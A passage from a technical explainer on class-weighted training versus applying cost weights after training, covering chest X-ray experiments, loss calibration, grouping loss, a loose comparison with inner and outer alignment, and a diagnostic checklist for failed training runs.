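They ran each kind of training five times. For ex-post weighting, they trained without weights, multiplied each predicted probability by its class weight and rescaled the results to add up to 1. They then scored both methods on the same weighted loss, using test images. The averages were:

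| Class with weight 99 | Share of training data | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex-post weighting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (cloudy areas in the lung) | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
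| Maple tree, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five ex-post runs beat the best of the five weighted runs. For pneumonia, ex-post weighting did better at every epoch. Autor and colleagues also tried weighting all the X-ray classes by inverse frequency, and ex-post weighting again had the lower loss, at 0.696 against 0.723.

The decisions differed less than the losses. Autor and colleagues measured the decisions by classification utility, which is the total weight of the correctly classified images divided by the number of images. Ex-post weighting raised it from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia, from 0.355 to 0.363 for pneumothorax, from 0.960 to 0.969 for maple trees and from 0.988 to 0.989 for cats. For cardiomegaly and infiltration, the averages were equal to three decimal places. This is expected, because a better probability changes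 the decision only if it changes which class ranks first. The utility figures are also noisy, because the test set contains only about 55 X-rays with pneumonia and each correct one counts as much as 99 others.

### Learning and choosing

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating a classifier's task into learning how likely each disease is for a given patient and choosing a prediction from those probabilities. They argue that class weights improve the choice but can make the learning worse.

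*Lecture 3* (Autor, 2026) compares this with differences between radiologists. A radiologist can detect more pneumonia by accepting more false alarms, and a ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the radiologist's threshold for diagnosis changes. Skill determines the radiologist's curve, and their view of the costs determines where they operate on it. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu studied 4.7 million cases read by 3,199 radiologists in the US veterans' health system. The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases of it. On a single ROC curve, more diagnoses would mean fewer misses, so the radiologists must have differed in skill. Engineers use class weights to move a classifier along its ROC curve, but Autor and colleagues argue that the weights also leave it with a worse curve.

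They separate the two parts mathematically. Let P be the classifier's prediction and Q the share of patients who are ill among those who receive that prediction. The average loss depends only on P and Q. The spread of Q describes what the classifier has learned, and the relation between Q and P describes how it chooses its predictions. For example, if 5 percent of the patients with a prediction of 0.84 are ill, then 0.84 is the correct prediction for a 99 to 1 loss. A better-trained classifier might still divide the same patients into two groups, with risks of 1 percent and 9 percent.

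Their argument has four steps:

1. A large weight on pneumonia pushes the best predictions towards 1. At 99 to 1, the best prediction is 0.96 for a patient with a 20 percent risk and 0.99 for one with a 50 percent risk.
2. Over much of the range, then, a large difference in risk makes little difference to the best prediction.
3. Learning to tell such patients apart therefore lowers the loss only slightly.
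4. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so training does little to improve these distinctions.

In the extreme case, where one class has all the weight, a network can minimise the loss by always predicting that class, so learning to distinguish the classes doesn't reduce the loss any further.

### The marginal value of learning

For two classes, let w be the weight on illness and 1 − w the weight on health. A 99 to 1 cost ratio corresponds to w = 0.99, and unweighted training to w = 0.5. If the classifier knows that a patient's risk is q and makes the best prediction p for that risk, the remaining expected loss is

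R(q) = −wq log p − (1 − w)(1 − q) log(1 − p).

A small change in q also changes p. But p already minimises the loss, so the change in p has no first-order effect, and the slope is

R′(q) = −w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p).

Autor and colleagues use this slope to describe the marginal incentive to learn. It is an incomplete measure, because without weights the slope is zero at a risk of 50 percent, where an informative X-ray would be very useful. Learning doesn't change the average risk of a group of patients. It splits the group into patients with higher and lower risks, and the benefit of a small split depends on how strongly R curves. Differentiating again gives the size of the curvature,

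w(1 − w) / [q(1 − q)(wq + (1 − w)(1 − q))].

The last column of the table divides the curvature with weights by the curvature without them.

| Risk q | Slope, unweighted | Slope, 99 to 1 | Value of a small split, relative to unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5.76 | 6.85 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 3.45 | 2.38 | 1.80 |
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
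| 0.9 | −1.10 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | −2.30 | −0.09 | 0.02 |

The weights flatten the slope over most of the range, as Autor and colleagues say. They also note that, with weights, the slope is higher at extreme probabilities, so weighted training could conceivably be better where early learning is very easy. The weighted slope is steeper at a risk of one in 100,000, but near certainty it is higher only because it is less negative.

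Suppose a group of patients has an average risk of 50 percent, and a feature in their X-rays splits them into equal halves with risks of 40 and 60 percent. Learning this feature lowers the average loss by 0.0101 without weights and by 0.0004 with them.

Below a risk of 1 percent, however, the weights increase the value of learning. The crossover is exactly at the decision threshold because the weights here add up to 1. A different scale would move the crossover but would not change the comparison between rows. Relative to a split at 50 percent, a split at 0.1 percent is worth about 45 times as much with the weights as without them.

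This pattern means the weighted loss favours the distinctions that matter to the person whose costs the weights express, in line with the aligned learning premise. A doctor with a 99 to 1 cost ratio flags a patient whether the risk is 40 or 60 percent, but the decision depends on whether it is 0.5 or 2 percent. Flattening alone therefore cannot explain why weighted training scores worse on the weighted loss.

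The effect would also be much weaker at more typical cost ratios. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimated from the radiologists' decisions that the radiologists treat a missed pneumonia, on average, as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, a split at 50 percent keeps 45 percent of its unweighted value, compared with 4 percent at 99 to 1.

The explanation works if learning has a cost of its own. Suppose that learning the feature in the 40 and 60 percent example has a cost of 0.001 in units of loss. Unweighted training then learns the feature, because the gain of 0.0101 exceeds that cost, and weighted training does not. An engineer who applies the costs afterwards uses the extra information to score 0.0004 better on the weighted loss. In such a model, the advantage of applying the costs afterwards can never exceed the difference in learning costs between the two methods, so a large advantage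 requires large obstacles to learning. Autor's lecture explicitly assumes that frictions keep the machine learner from acquiring perfect information.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) provide some independent evidence for this view in *Modeling machine learning*. They varied the loss function of a network that detects pneumonia and found that the network deviated systematically from the best learning strategy available for its training loss. Changes in the loss affected learning much as they would for a person who finds learning effortful. These results leave open which part of the training process causes this behaviour. According to Autor and colleagues, multiplying all the weights by a larger number would not solve the problem, because the engineer would have to reduce the step size to match.

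### Which limits can produce the gap

Ex-post weighting performs as well as weighted training, but no better, when data are unlimited, the model is sufficiently flexible and optimisation is perfect. This is because correcting the true probabilities for the costs gives exactly the predictions that minimise the weighted loss. Ex-post weighting can therefore do better only when data, flexibility or optimisation is limited.

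Limited flexibility alone cannot produce it either. A network computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Multiplying the odds of pneumonia by 99 is the same as adding log 99, or about 4.6, to its score. The last layer of a standard classifier has an adjustable constant for each class, so it can make this addition itself. The corrected version of an unweighted network is therefore one of the networks that weighted training could have found, and

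lowest weighted loss of any such network ≤ weighted loss of the corrected network.

If weighted training minimised the weighted loss over the whole population, it would do at least as well as adding the costs afterwards, however small the network. Adding them afterwards can therefore do better only because of what Bottou and Bousquet call optimisation error or estimation error.

Both are plausible for the X-rays. At a prevalence of 0.3 percent, about 95 percent of batches of 16 contain no pneumonia, and the few that contain a case produce very large gradients. The training program also cut the step size tenfold whenever the validation loss stopped improving. The validation set contains only about 27 X-rays with pneumonia, so if the program used the weighted loss there, a few unusual patients could have made it cut the step size too early. In the CIFAR experiments, the program clipped gradients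 to a maximum length of 1, which can weaken the effect of a large class weight.

Estimation error is likely because the training set contains only about 190 X-rays with pneumonia, each with a weight of 99. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a standard measure of how much precision is lost through weighting, though it is exact only for simple averages. Here it is about 3,500, compared with the roughly 64,000 X-rays in the training set. Unweighted training can use all of them equally to learn what a healthy or diseased chest looks like.

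### Whether the experiments identify the cause

Autor and colleagues report test-image losses, which combine optimisation error and estimation error, so their results show that ex-post weighting did better but not why. One clue is that the lowest average test losses in the pneumonia experiment came within the first ten of the 40 epochs. They conclude that underfitting was not responsible. But when further training makes the test loss worse, the usual reason is overfitting, a form of estimation error.

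They also used the test data to select the best epoch of each run. This makes both methods look better than they would in practice, where an engineer can't see the test results when choosing, and it favours whichever method fluctuates more. This selection cannot explain the pneumonia result, because ex-post weighting was ahead throughout. The infiltration result is less secure because the difference is so small (0.214 against 0.211).

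Autor and colleagues consider a statistical explanation based on the Gauss–Markov theorem, which implies that unweighted estimates in linear regression are more precise than weighted ones when the noise is equally large for all observations. Their main objection is that, if this were the explanation, unweighted training should do better even without the ex-post correction. Its uncorrected predictions instead had a much higher weighted loss than those from weighted training.

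This objection is not convincing for classifiers. In a correctly specified linear regression, weights do not change the coefficients the engineer is trying to estimate, so unweighted estimates need no correction. In a classifier, class weights do change the best prediction. Suppose a patient's risk is 5 percent and the network estimates it exactly. With class weights of 99 to 1, the expected loss is 14.9 if the network outputs 0.05 and 2.6 if it outputs 0.84. Uncorrected predictions would score badly even if the network estimated every probability exactly, so their poor score is not evidence against the statistical explanation.

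The differences between diseases offer another test. If flattening causes the gap, the gap should be largest where the weights push predictions closest to 1. The prevalence of each disease gives its best prediction for a patient whose X-ray the network has not yet seen:

| Disease with weight 99 | Best prediction from prevalence alone | Reduction in loss from ex-post weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.23 | 7.0% |
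| Cardiomegaly | 0.55 | 4.5% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.71 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration | 0.92 | 1.4% |

The gap is smallest for infiltration, where the predictions start closest to 1, and largest for pneumonia, where they start lowest. Weighting by inverse frequency doesn't push the starting prediction towards any class, but ex-post weighting still reduced the loss by 3.7 percent. Estimation error fits these results better, since pneumonia has the fewest training examples and infiltration the most, although the two diseases in between are in the wrong order. Cats fit the flattening account better. Their starting prediction is also 0.92, the training data contains 5,000 of them, and their relative gap is the largest of all, though the absolute gap is only 0.009. The classes also differ in how hard they are to recognise, so six classes are too few to decide between the two explanations.

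Part of the gap may come from overconfidence rather than worse learning. Autor and colleagues correct the unweighted predictions but score the weighted ones without correction. If the weighted network is overconfident, its loss will be higher even if it has learned just as much. In earlier work on a two-class version of the task, Caplin and colleagues found that weighted predictions stayed close to the best ones for their loss at weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, so choosing worked well. However, they averaged the predictions of several networks, which tends to reduce overconfidence, whereas the later experiments scored individual networks.

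The number of classes also seems to matter. Autor and colleagues mention that earlier work on pneumonia with only two classes found effects that were statistically significant but economically small. They infer that the problem grows with the complexity of the task, so the choice between the two methods may make little difference to an engineer with an ordinary two-class detector.

### Comparisons with other data and models

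Elkan argued in 2001 that changing the class balance has little effect on the classifiers that standard methods produce. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so changing the balance only changes its estimate of how common each class is. A decision tree repeatedly splits the data on whichever feature best separates the classes. Elkan proved that for one common measure of separation, the best feature doesn't depend on the class balance, and argued that for others the effect is usually small. Pruning, which removes branches after the tree has grown, is very sensitive to the balance, so Elkan advised against pruning. These arguments suggest that for Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, training on the costs should do about as well as adding them afterwards, but they don't cover networks trained by gradient descent.

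Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, made a broader comparison, with nine public datasets on fraud, marketing, customer churn and credit. The costs differed from case to case, for example with the amount of a fraudulent transaction. They trained three kinds of model on plain cross-entropy, on cross-entropy weighted by cost, and on the expected cost itself, treating the predicted probability as the chance of flagging the case. They measured savings, where 1 means perfect decisions and 0 means doing no better than the cheaper of flagging everybody and flagging nobody. The average savings were:

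| Model | Plain loss, cost-based threshold | Weighted loss, best threshold rule | Expected-cost loss, best threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Neural network | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Training on the costs helped only logistic regression, the least flexible of the three models. This matches the theory for models too simple to represent the true probabilities, a case that Vanderschueren and colleagues also mention. The other differences favour ex-post weighting but are mostly small. The choice of threshold mattered far more. The plain neural network saved only 0.12 with a threshold of 0.5. The weighted network saved 0.40 with that threshold but only 0.13 with the cost-based one. Using the cost-based threshold on a weighted network counts the costs twice unless the engineer first converts the outputs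 back to probabilities.

They also compared how well the models ranked cases, which a fixed correction for class costs cannot change. The models trained without costs had the best average ranks on AUC, as one would expect if weights impair learning. But their advantage was statistically significant only over the worst model, logistic regression trained on expected cost.

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, studied costs that depend on how clear-cut a case is. Misclassifying a comment that every annotator considers toxic, for instance, costs more than misclassifying one on which they disagree. Their measure is the cost of a model's errors as a percentage of the cost of getting everything wrong. Averaged over ten random seeds, the results were:

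| Task | No costs | Weighted training | Cost-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1.76 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| High blood pressure | 14.83 | 14.46 | 15.29 |
| Injured turkeys in photographs | 4.16 | 3.55 | 3.67 |
| Wild or cultivated plants in photographs | 10.39 | 11.08 | 10.38 |
| Synthetic data | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Weighted training did better than the threshold method on three tasks and worse on two. The 95 percent confidence intervals on the blood pressure and photograph tasks extend 0.3 to 1.1 points either way, so chance could explain many of the differences.

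On the plant task, whether weighting helped depended on how much of the network Kang and Mussmann trained. The figures above come from training only a logistic regression on top of a frozen pretrained network, where weighting raised the cost from 10.39 to 11.08 percent. When they trained the whole network, weighting lowered the cost from 9.34 to 8.77 percent. They suggest that weighting helps when the input features predict the costs, and that training the whole network lets it learn such features.

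This reversal is hard to reconcile with the explanation that training on the costs damages learning. Such damage should be worse when training the whole network, which involves learning far more than fitting a logistic regression on fixed features, but the harm appeared in the logistic regression. Poor local minima cannot be the cause because the logistic regression's loss is convex. That leaves estimation error or a poor match between the loss and the final cost. The costs are also questionable because they came from a language model's confidence ratings.

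These results carry over only partly to class weights. When costs vary between cases and are unknown at the time of the decision, the engineer can apply them afterwards only by also predicting them, which gives weighted training an advantage. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* describes a related difficulty in problems where several predicted quantities combine to determine each cost. The paper constructs cases where predicting first and optimising afterwards is worse by an arbitrarily large factor, and others where it is optimal. Suppose a shop's revenue is price times demand. If price and demand are correlated, multiplying separate predictions of their averages does not give the average revenue. A fixed cost ratio between two classes avoids this difficulty, since the best decision depends only on the probability of illness.

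### Internal and external alignment

Autor and colleagues present their findings as a problem of AI alignment, which concerns whether AI systems do what people intend. In their terms, external alignment holds if the loss function leads to a model that, combined with a decision rule, gives the person the highest expected utility. Internal alignment holds if training on a loss function produces the model that does best on that loss function.

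They test each kind of alignment by comparing weighted training with ex-post weighting, which trains without weights and corrects the predictions afterwards. Internal alignment fails if the corrected predictions have a lower weighted loss than the predictions from weighted training. External alignment fails if the corrected predictions lead to decisions with a higher classification utility. For pneumonia, both failed, since ex-post weighting lowered the loss by 7 percent and raised the utility by 6 percent. For cardiomegaly, only internal alignment failed, since ex-post weighting lowered the loss by 4.5 percent but left the average utility unchanged. A hospital that cares only about the final classifications would have lost nothing by using weighted training for cardiomegaly.

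They compare their division into choosing and learning with the distinction between inner and outer alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019). That paper is about trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, which it calls mesa-optimisers. Outer alignment means that the training loss matches what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the objective the trained model pursues matches the training loss.

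In Autor and colleagues' version, the inner problem is to choose predictions that reflect the costs, given the probabilities. The outer problem is to learn those probabilities from the images, given how the model will use them to choose predictions. They argue that weighting the loss to solve the inner problem can make the outer one harder.

The analogy is loose. Autor and colleagues say they do not claim that their classifiers are mesa-optimisers, only that one can analyse them as if they were optimising. Their outer problem also differs from the usual one. The cost-weighted loss is close to outer alignment by construction, in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because the predictions that minimise it lead to the decisions with the lowest expected cost. There is also no sign of an inner alignment failure in that sense. A network with a loss of 0.805 instead of 0.749 predicts less well,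 but that is no reason to think it is optimising for a different objective.

The cause of the gap affects what an engineer should do. If the cause is estimation error, more X-rays of patients with pneumonia should narrow the gap, and applying the costs after training avoids much of the problem in the meantime. If the model has the wrong objective, more data of the same kind would not necessarily improve it, and rescaling its outputs would leave that objective in place. Autor and colleagues expect such side effects of a loss function to become more severe in more complex systems, but their evidence comes from comparing two-class and many-class image classifiers.

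## How to find out which failure has occurred

Several of these failures look alike on a loss curve. The loss can be high and flat because a layer of units has died, because the network is still slowly learning the rare class, or because large steps keep moving the weights out of a good minimum. The checks below tell these cases apart, starting with those that need no extra training runs.

### Training loss and test loss

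The engineer can compute the weighted loss separately on the training patients and on held-out patients, and compare both with the loss of the best constant prediction. With 5 percent of patients ill and a cost ratio of 99 to 1, the best constant prediction has a loss of 2.60 per patient. A training loss near 2.60 means the network has learned almost nothing about individual patients, even if the loss has fallen a long way since training began. The engineer can then check whether a layer has died by counting the hidden units that output zero for every training patient.

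If the training loss is well below a constant predictor's but the test loss is near or above it, the failure is probably estimation error. Overconfidence can raise the test loss even while the decisions improve, so the engineer should also add up the costs of the held-out errors. If the training loss is close to zero, the cost weights have probably lost much of their effect.

### Each class over time

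The total loss can hide a class that the network has barely begun to learn. Plotting the loss for ill and healthy patients separately after each epoch shows such a class, as does measuring recall at the cutoff the hospital will use. If one class's training loss is still falling when the run ends, the network needs more training. A flat curve is weaker evidence that learning has finished, because the nine-parameter network of Yang and colleagues solved its problem only after a long plateau.

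Unstable updates make the loss jump after batches that contain ill patients. To confirm this, the engineer can continue from the same parameters with a step size a tenth as large. If the training loss drops quickly, noise was keeping it high, because a network at a poor local minimum would not improve. The engineer can also count how often gradient clipping shortens the gradients of those batches, since frequent clipping there lowers the effective cost ratio.

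### Several random starts

Repeating the run from different random initial parameters shows whether the stopping point depends on them. If some runs reach a much lower training loss than others, the runs with the higher loss stopped at poor points. If all runs reach the same training loss but produce models that classify new patients differently, the training data don't determine how those patients should be classified.

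A few starts are not always enough. Training Safran and Shamir's 18-unit networks failed from 90 percent of starts, so five starts would include a successful one only 41 percent of the time.

Repeated runs also show whether a difference between two methods is larger than chance variation. Autor and colleagues ran each method five times in their pneumonia experiment, and the two average losses differed by more than three times the range of losses within either method.

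### A sweep of the cost ratio

Training the same network at several cost ratios, such as 1, 10 and 99, shows whether the weights affect its decisions. The share of held-out patients the network flags should rise with the ratio. Larger weights also make SGD take larger steps, so the engineer should rescale them to keep the comparison fair. Autor and colleagues scaled their weights so that predicting the class frequencies for every image had the same expected loss with and without weights. In a two-class task where 5 percent of patients are ill, this scaling turns weights of 99 and 1 into 1.32 and 0.013.

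If the network switches from flagging nobody to flagging everybody as the cost ratio rises, its output does not depend on its input. With 5 percent of patients ill, the switch comes at a ratio of 19 to 1, where the best constant prediction passes 0.5. If the flagged share hardly moves and the network makes no training errors, the weights have lost their effect. If the share hardly moves even though training errors remain, clipping may have cancelled the weights. The share may also hardly move for a harmless reason, which is that the X-rays leave little doubt about the diagnosis. The network should then make few errors on held-out patients too.

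### An unweighted benchmark

The most informative extra run trains the same architecture without class weights. The engineer multiplies this model's predicted odds of illness by the cost ratio and computes the weighted loss of the corrected predictions on the training data. If that loss is lower than the weighted run's, the weighted run has not reached its optimum, because weighted training could have produced the same predictions.

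In the example with 200 patients and a single hidden unit, the weighted run in which this unit died had a loss of 1.652. A successful unweighted run predicts risks of 0.05 and 0.40. Multiplying the odds by 9 changes these to 0.32 and 0.86, which give a weighted loss of 1.301. This lower loss shows that the weighted run got stuck at a worse solution. If the unit had also died in the unweighted run, the corrected loss would have been 1.652 too, and the comparison would not have revealed the failure. The unweighted benchmark therefore needs several starts as well.

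The same comparison on test data helps to identify the kind of failure:

| Benchmark's loss on training data | Benchmark's loss on test data | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Weighted training stopped short of its optimum |
| Higher | Lower | Weighted training fits its sample better and new patients worse, a sign of estimation error |
| Higher | Higher | Weighted training is working, perhaps because the model is too simple to represent the true risks |
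| Lower | Higher | Weighted training stopped short, and this helped on new patients |

If training included an L2 penalty, the comparison on training data should include it too, because the weighted run was minimising the sum of the weighted loss and the penalty. An engineer who stopped the run early on purpose should expect it to fall short of the training optimum. If both networks fit the training data perfectly, both losses are close to zero and the difference between them means little.

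### Loss calibration

Predictions are loss-calibrated if the engineer could not lower the weighted loss by replacing every instance of one prediction with some other value. To test this, the engineer recovers the probabilities that the weighted predictions imply,

q(y) = [p(y)/w(y)] / Σ [p(k)/w(k)],

and compares them with the observed frequencies. With two classes and a weight of w on illness against 1 on health, the implied risk is p/(p + w(1 − p)). Caplin and colleagues prove that predictions are loss-calibrated exactly when the implied probabilities match the frequencies.

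Suppose a network trained at 99 to 1 gives each of 4,000 held-out patients one of four predictions, with 1,000 patients in each group:

| Prediction | Implied risk | Patients actually ill | Best prediction for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.4% | 12 (1.2%) | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 1.5% | 20 (2.0%) | 0.67 |
| 0.84 | 5.0% | 40 (4.0%) | 0.80 |
| 0.96 | 19.5% | 100 (10.0%) | 0.92 |

For the top row, the implied risk is 0.30/(0.30 + 99 × 0.70) = 0.0043, or 0.43 percent, but 1.2 percent of these patients are ill. Changing their prediction from 0.30 to 0.55 would lower their average weighted loss from 1.78 to 1.50, so the network is not loss-calibrated. The change would also reverse the decision from clearing the group to flagging it, which would lower the cost from 12 × 99 = 1,188 to 988. The other three predictions are also wrong, but they lead to the right decision.

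With only 12 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the group's risk runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 percent. This excludes the implied risk of 0.4 percent but includes the decision threshold of 1 percent, so the data are stronger evidence that the network is miscalibrated than that its decision is wrong.

This network is overconfident because its predictions are too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk patients. If training has changed the cost ratio instead, the predicted odds exceed the observed odds by the same factor in every group, and that factor is the effective ratio. For example, if 5 percent of the patients with a prediction of 0.50 are ill, the effective ratio is 19 to 1. The cost ratio changes in this way when the software divides each batch's loss by the sum of its weights.

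When predictions within a group differ, the engineer should convert each one to a risk before averaging. If half the group has a prediction of 0.50 and half has 0.98, the implied risks are 1 and 33 percent, which average 17 percent. Converting the average prediction of 0.74 would instead give 2.8 percent.

Caplin and colleagues used this test in 2022 and found that weighted predictions stayed close to the best ones for their loss. They ran it on CheXNeXt, a successor of CheXNet, with 112,120 chest X-rays. At each weight, they trained 400 networks and averaged each X-ray's predictions over the 80 networks that had it in their test data. They sorted the X-rays into ten groups by prediction and compared each group's share of pneumonia cases with the share that loss calibration requires. In 2025 Caplin and colleagues reported the same close fit when pneumonia had 0.7 of the total weight.

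The evidence for this fit is a visual comparison of curves, and a single network may fail the test even when the average of 80 networks passes it.

### What loss calibration misses

A network can pass the test without distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones. If 5 percent of patients are ill and the network outputs 0.84 for everybody, the implied risk and the observed risk are both 5 percent.

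The CheXNeXt networks are a less extreme case. Because they were close to loss-calibrated, Caplin and colleagues could convert each set of predictions into the best ones for any of the weights and compare what the networks had learned:

| Pneumonia weight in the scoring loss | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.03750 | 0.03752 | 0.03762 |
| 0.9 | 0.03349 | 0.03352 | 0.03362 |
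| 0.99 | 0.01365 | 0.01366 | 0.01370 |

Training with a weight of 0.7 gave the lowest loss in every row. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that each training weight was best for its own loss (p = 0.001). Training with a weight of 0.99 therefore produced loss-calibrated predictions but not the lowest available loss, although the difference was only 0.4 percent.

All the networks performed much more like a constant prediction, which ignores the X-ray, than their calibration suggests. Pneumonia was present in 1.27 percent of the images, so the best constant prediction has a loss of about 0.0154 at a weight of 0.99. The networks trained at that weight had a loss 11 percent lower. Some pneumonias may be impossible to recognise from an X-ray alone, so it is unclear how much further the networks could have improved.

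Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, describe the missing knowledge as grouping loss, the variance of the true risks among patients with the same prediction. *Beyond calibration* (2022) proves that an invertible recalibration leaves this loss unchanged. Dividing the odds by 99 is invertible, so it corrects the calibration of the predictions without reducing their grouping loss.

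Suppose that the patients with a prediction of 0.84 have an average risk of 5 percent, but half of them have a risk of 0.2 percent and half a risk of 9.8 percent. The network flags them all, at an expected cost of 0.95 per patient. A better-informed network would clear the low-risk half, for 0.55. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this extra cost is at most

(C/2) × [√(V + d²) − d],

where C is the sum of the two error costs, V is the grouping loss and d is the distance between the average risk and the decision threshold. Here the bound is 1.12, while the actual extra cost is 0.40. To estimate V, the engineer can divide patients with the same prediction into groups by their other features and compare how many are ill. This finds only the differences that the chosen groups reveal.

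### When a threshold is enough

Ex-post weighting requires accurate probabilities near the decision threshold and costs that are known by the time the classifier is in use. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibrating the predictions and then applying the cost-based threshold gives the lowest expected cost of any rule that uses only those predictions. If the observed risk never falls as the prediction rises, moving the threshold without recalibrating works equally well, but finding the right threshold requires the same calibration data.

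When miscalibration puts a group of patients on the wrong side of the threshold, the extra cost per patient is

C × |observed risk − decision threshold|.

For the top group in the calibration table, this is 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 per patient, or 200 for the 1,000 patients, which is the difference between 1,188 and 988. Errors far from the threshold can be harmless. At 99 to 1, the threshold is 1 percent, so predicting a risk of 90 percent when the true risk is 60 percent doesn't change the decision. Predicting 0.2 percent when the true risk is 3 percent does change it, and adds 2 to the expected cost per patient.

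A low threshold therefore requires many calibration patients. Among 1,000 patients with a risk of 1 percent, about 10 are ill, and the confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 1.8 percent. The calibration patients should also be absent from the training data, since a network that has memorised that data gives nearly all the patients in it probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their formulas on hate-speech detection, using six pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds. The estimated cost of miscalibration explained 88 percent of the variation in how much recalibration helped. Standard measures of calibration error explained very little, because they average over all predictions and ignore the threshold. The most effective recalibration method was isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing step function to the observed frequencies. Fine-tuning the last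 layer gave larger gains because it can also reduce the grouping loss.

Models trained on resampled data need recalibration, but the evidence on how well it works is mixed. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) finds that one recalibration step on held-out data restored tree-based models to roughly their original calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for imbalanced data, cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration did not always correct the miscalibration. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) reports that in earlier simulations, tuning the threshold alone could match the sensitivity gains from resampling. It is therefore safer to start by training on the original data and adjusting the threshold.

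Adjusting the threshold is also more convenient when costs change. If a hospital lowers its cost ratio from 99 to 20, it can move the threshold from 0.01 to 0.048 without retraining the network.

### Retraining the last layer

Retraining only the last layer on new patients can restore the effect of the cost weights. When there are more patients than inputs to this linear layer, it often cannot separate the classes, so its optimum again depends on the cost weights.

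*Thumb on the Scale* calculates the best weight for equalising the two classes' error rates. Its model assumes squared loss and two round clouds of data, with each centre s standard deviations from the midpoint. Let π be the rare class's share of the data and δ the number of inputs divided by the number of retraining cases. The weight on the rare class should then be

(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ).

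With plentiful data, δ is close to zero and this is the usual inverse-frequency weight. For a rare class with a 20 percent share, the weight rises from 4.2 at δ = 0.02 to 7 at δ = 0.2 and 25 at δ = 0.35. When δ is 0.4 or more, no finite weight equalises the error rates.

For s = 2, δ = 0.2 and a 20 percent share, the paper's equations give these error rates:

| Method | Rare class | Common class |
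|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Inverse-frequency weight of 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Adjusted weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Discarding common cases until the classes are equal | 9.1% | 9.1% |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from using weights at all. Replacing the usual weight with the adjusted one lowers the worse error rate by only about 0.1 percentage points and raises the common class's error by 1.4 points, although the paper describes the adjusted weight as strongly outperforming the usual one.

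Classes that lie further apart need less weight. With the same δ and class shares, unweighted training has the lower worst-class error once s exceeds about 3.6, but that error is then below 0.2 percent with either method.

*Thumb on the Scale* also retrained the last layer of an image network on small sets of new pictures. One task was to recognise straight hair, which 21 percent of the celebrities in the photographs had. The other was to tell planes from trucks, and planes made up 9 percent of the pictures. Most of the layer's inputs carried little information, so the paper calculated δ by counting only the directions that captured 99 percent of the variance, which were three for hair and two for planes.

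With 20 pictures, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 instead of 3.8 for hair and 21.5 instead of 10.1 for planes. The larger weights improved worst-class accuracy in both tasks, but the results varied a lot between samples because 20 pictures include only one or two planes. With 1,000 hair pictures, the best weight still differed from the inverse-frequency one, possibly because the retraining and test pictures differed slightly. For telling deer from horses with 20 pictures, no weight up to 60 equalised the error rates, as the formula predicts.

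The formula does not cover cases where the cost ratio is stated. If there are many patients per informative input, a weight equal to that ratio should be about right. If there are few, the engineer has to compare several weights on more held-out data. Retraining cannot recover information that the frozen layers have discarded.

### Symptoms, causes and repairs

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
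|---|---|---|
| Training loss equals that of the best constant prediction, and a whole layer is inactive | Poor local minimum | New random start, more hidden units, leaky ReLUs |
| Training loss differs widely between starts, or the corrected unweighted run beats the weighted run on training data | Poor local minimum or unfinished training | More starts, extra width, longer training |
| One class's training loss is still falling when the run ends | Slow learning of that class | Longer training, a larger weight on that class, AdamW or Muon |
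| Loss jumps after batches with ill patients and drops when the steps shrink | Unstable SGD | Smaller steps, larger batches, resampling |
| Predicted odds exceed observed odds by a constant factor other than the cost ratio | Clipping or per-batch division by the weights | Higher clipping bound, division by a fixed number |
| No training errors, and decisions barely change with the cost ratio | Weights have lost their effect | Early stopping, an L2 penalty (partial), an altered loss, weighted retraining of the last layer on new data |
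| Corrected unweighted run does better on test data but not on training data | Estimation error | Costs applied after training, more cases of the costly class |
| Implied risks are too extreme on held-out patients | Overconfidence | Isotonic recalibration, averaging several networks |
| Patients with the same prediction have clearly different risks | Model is too simple or has learned too little | Fine-tuning, a more flexible model |
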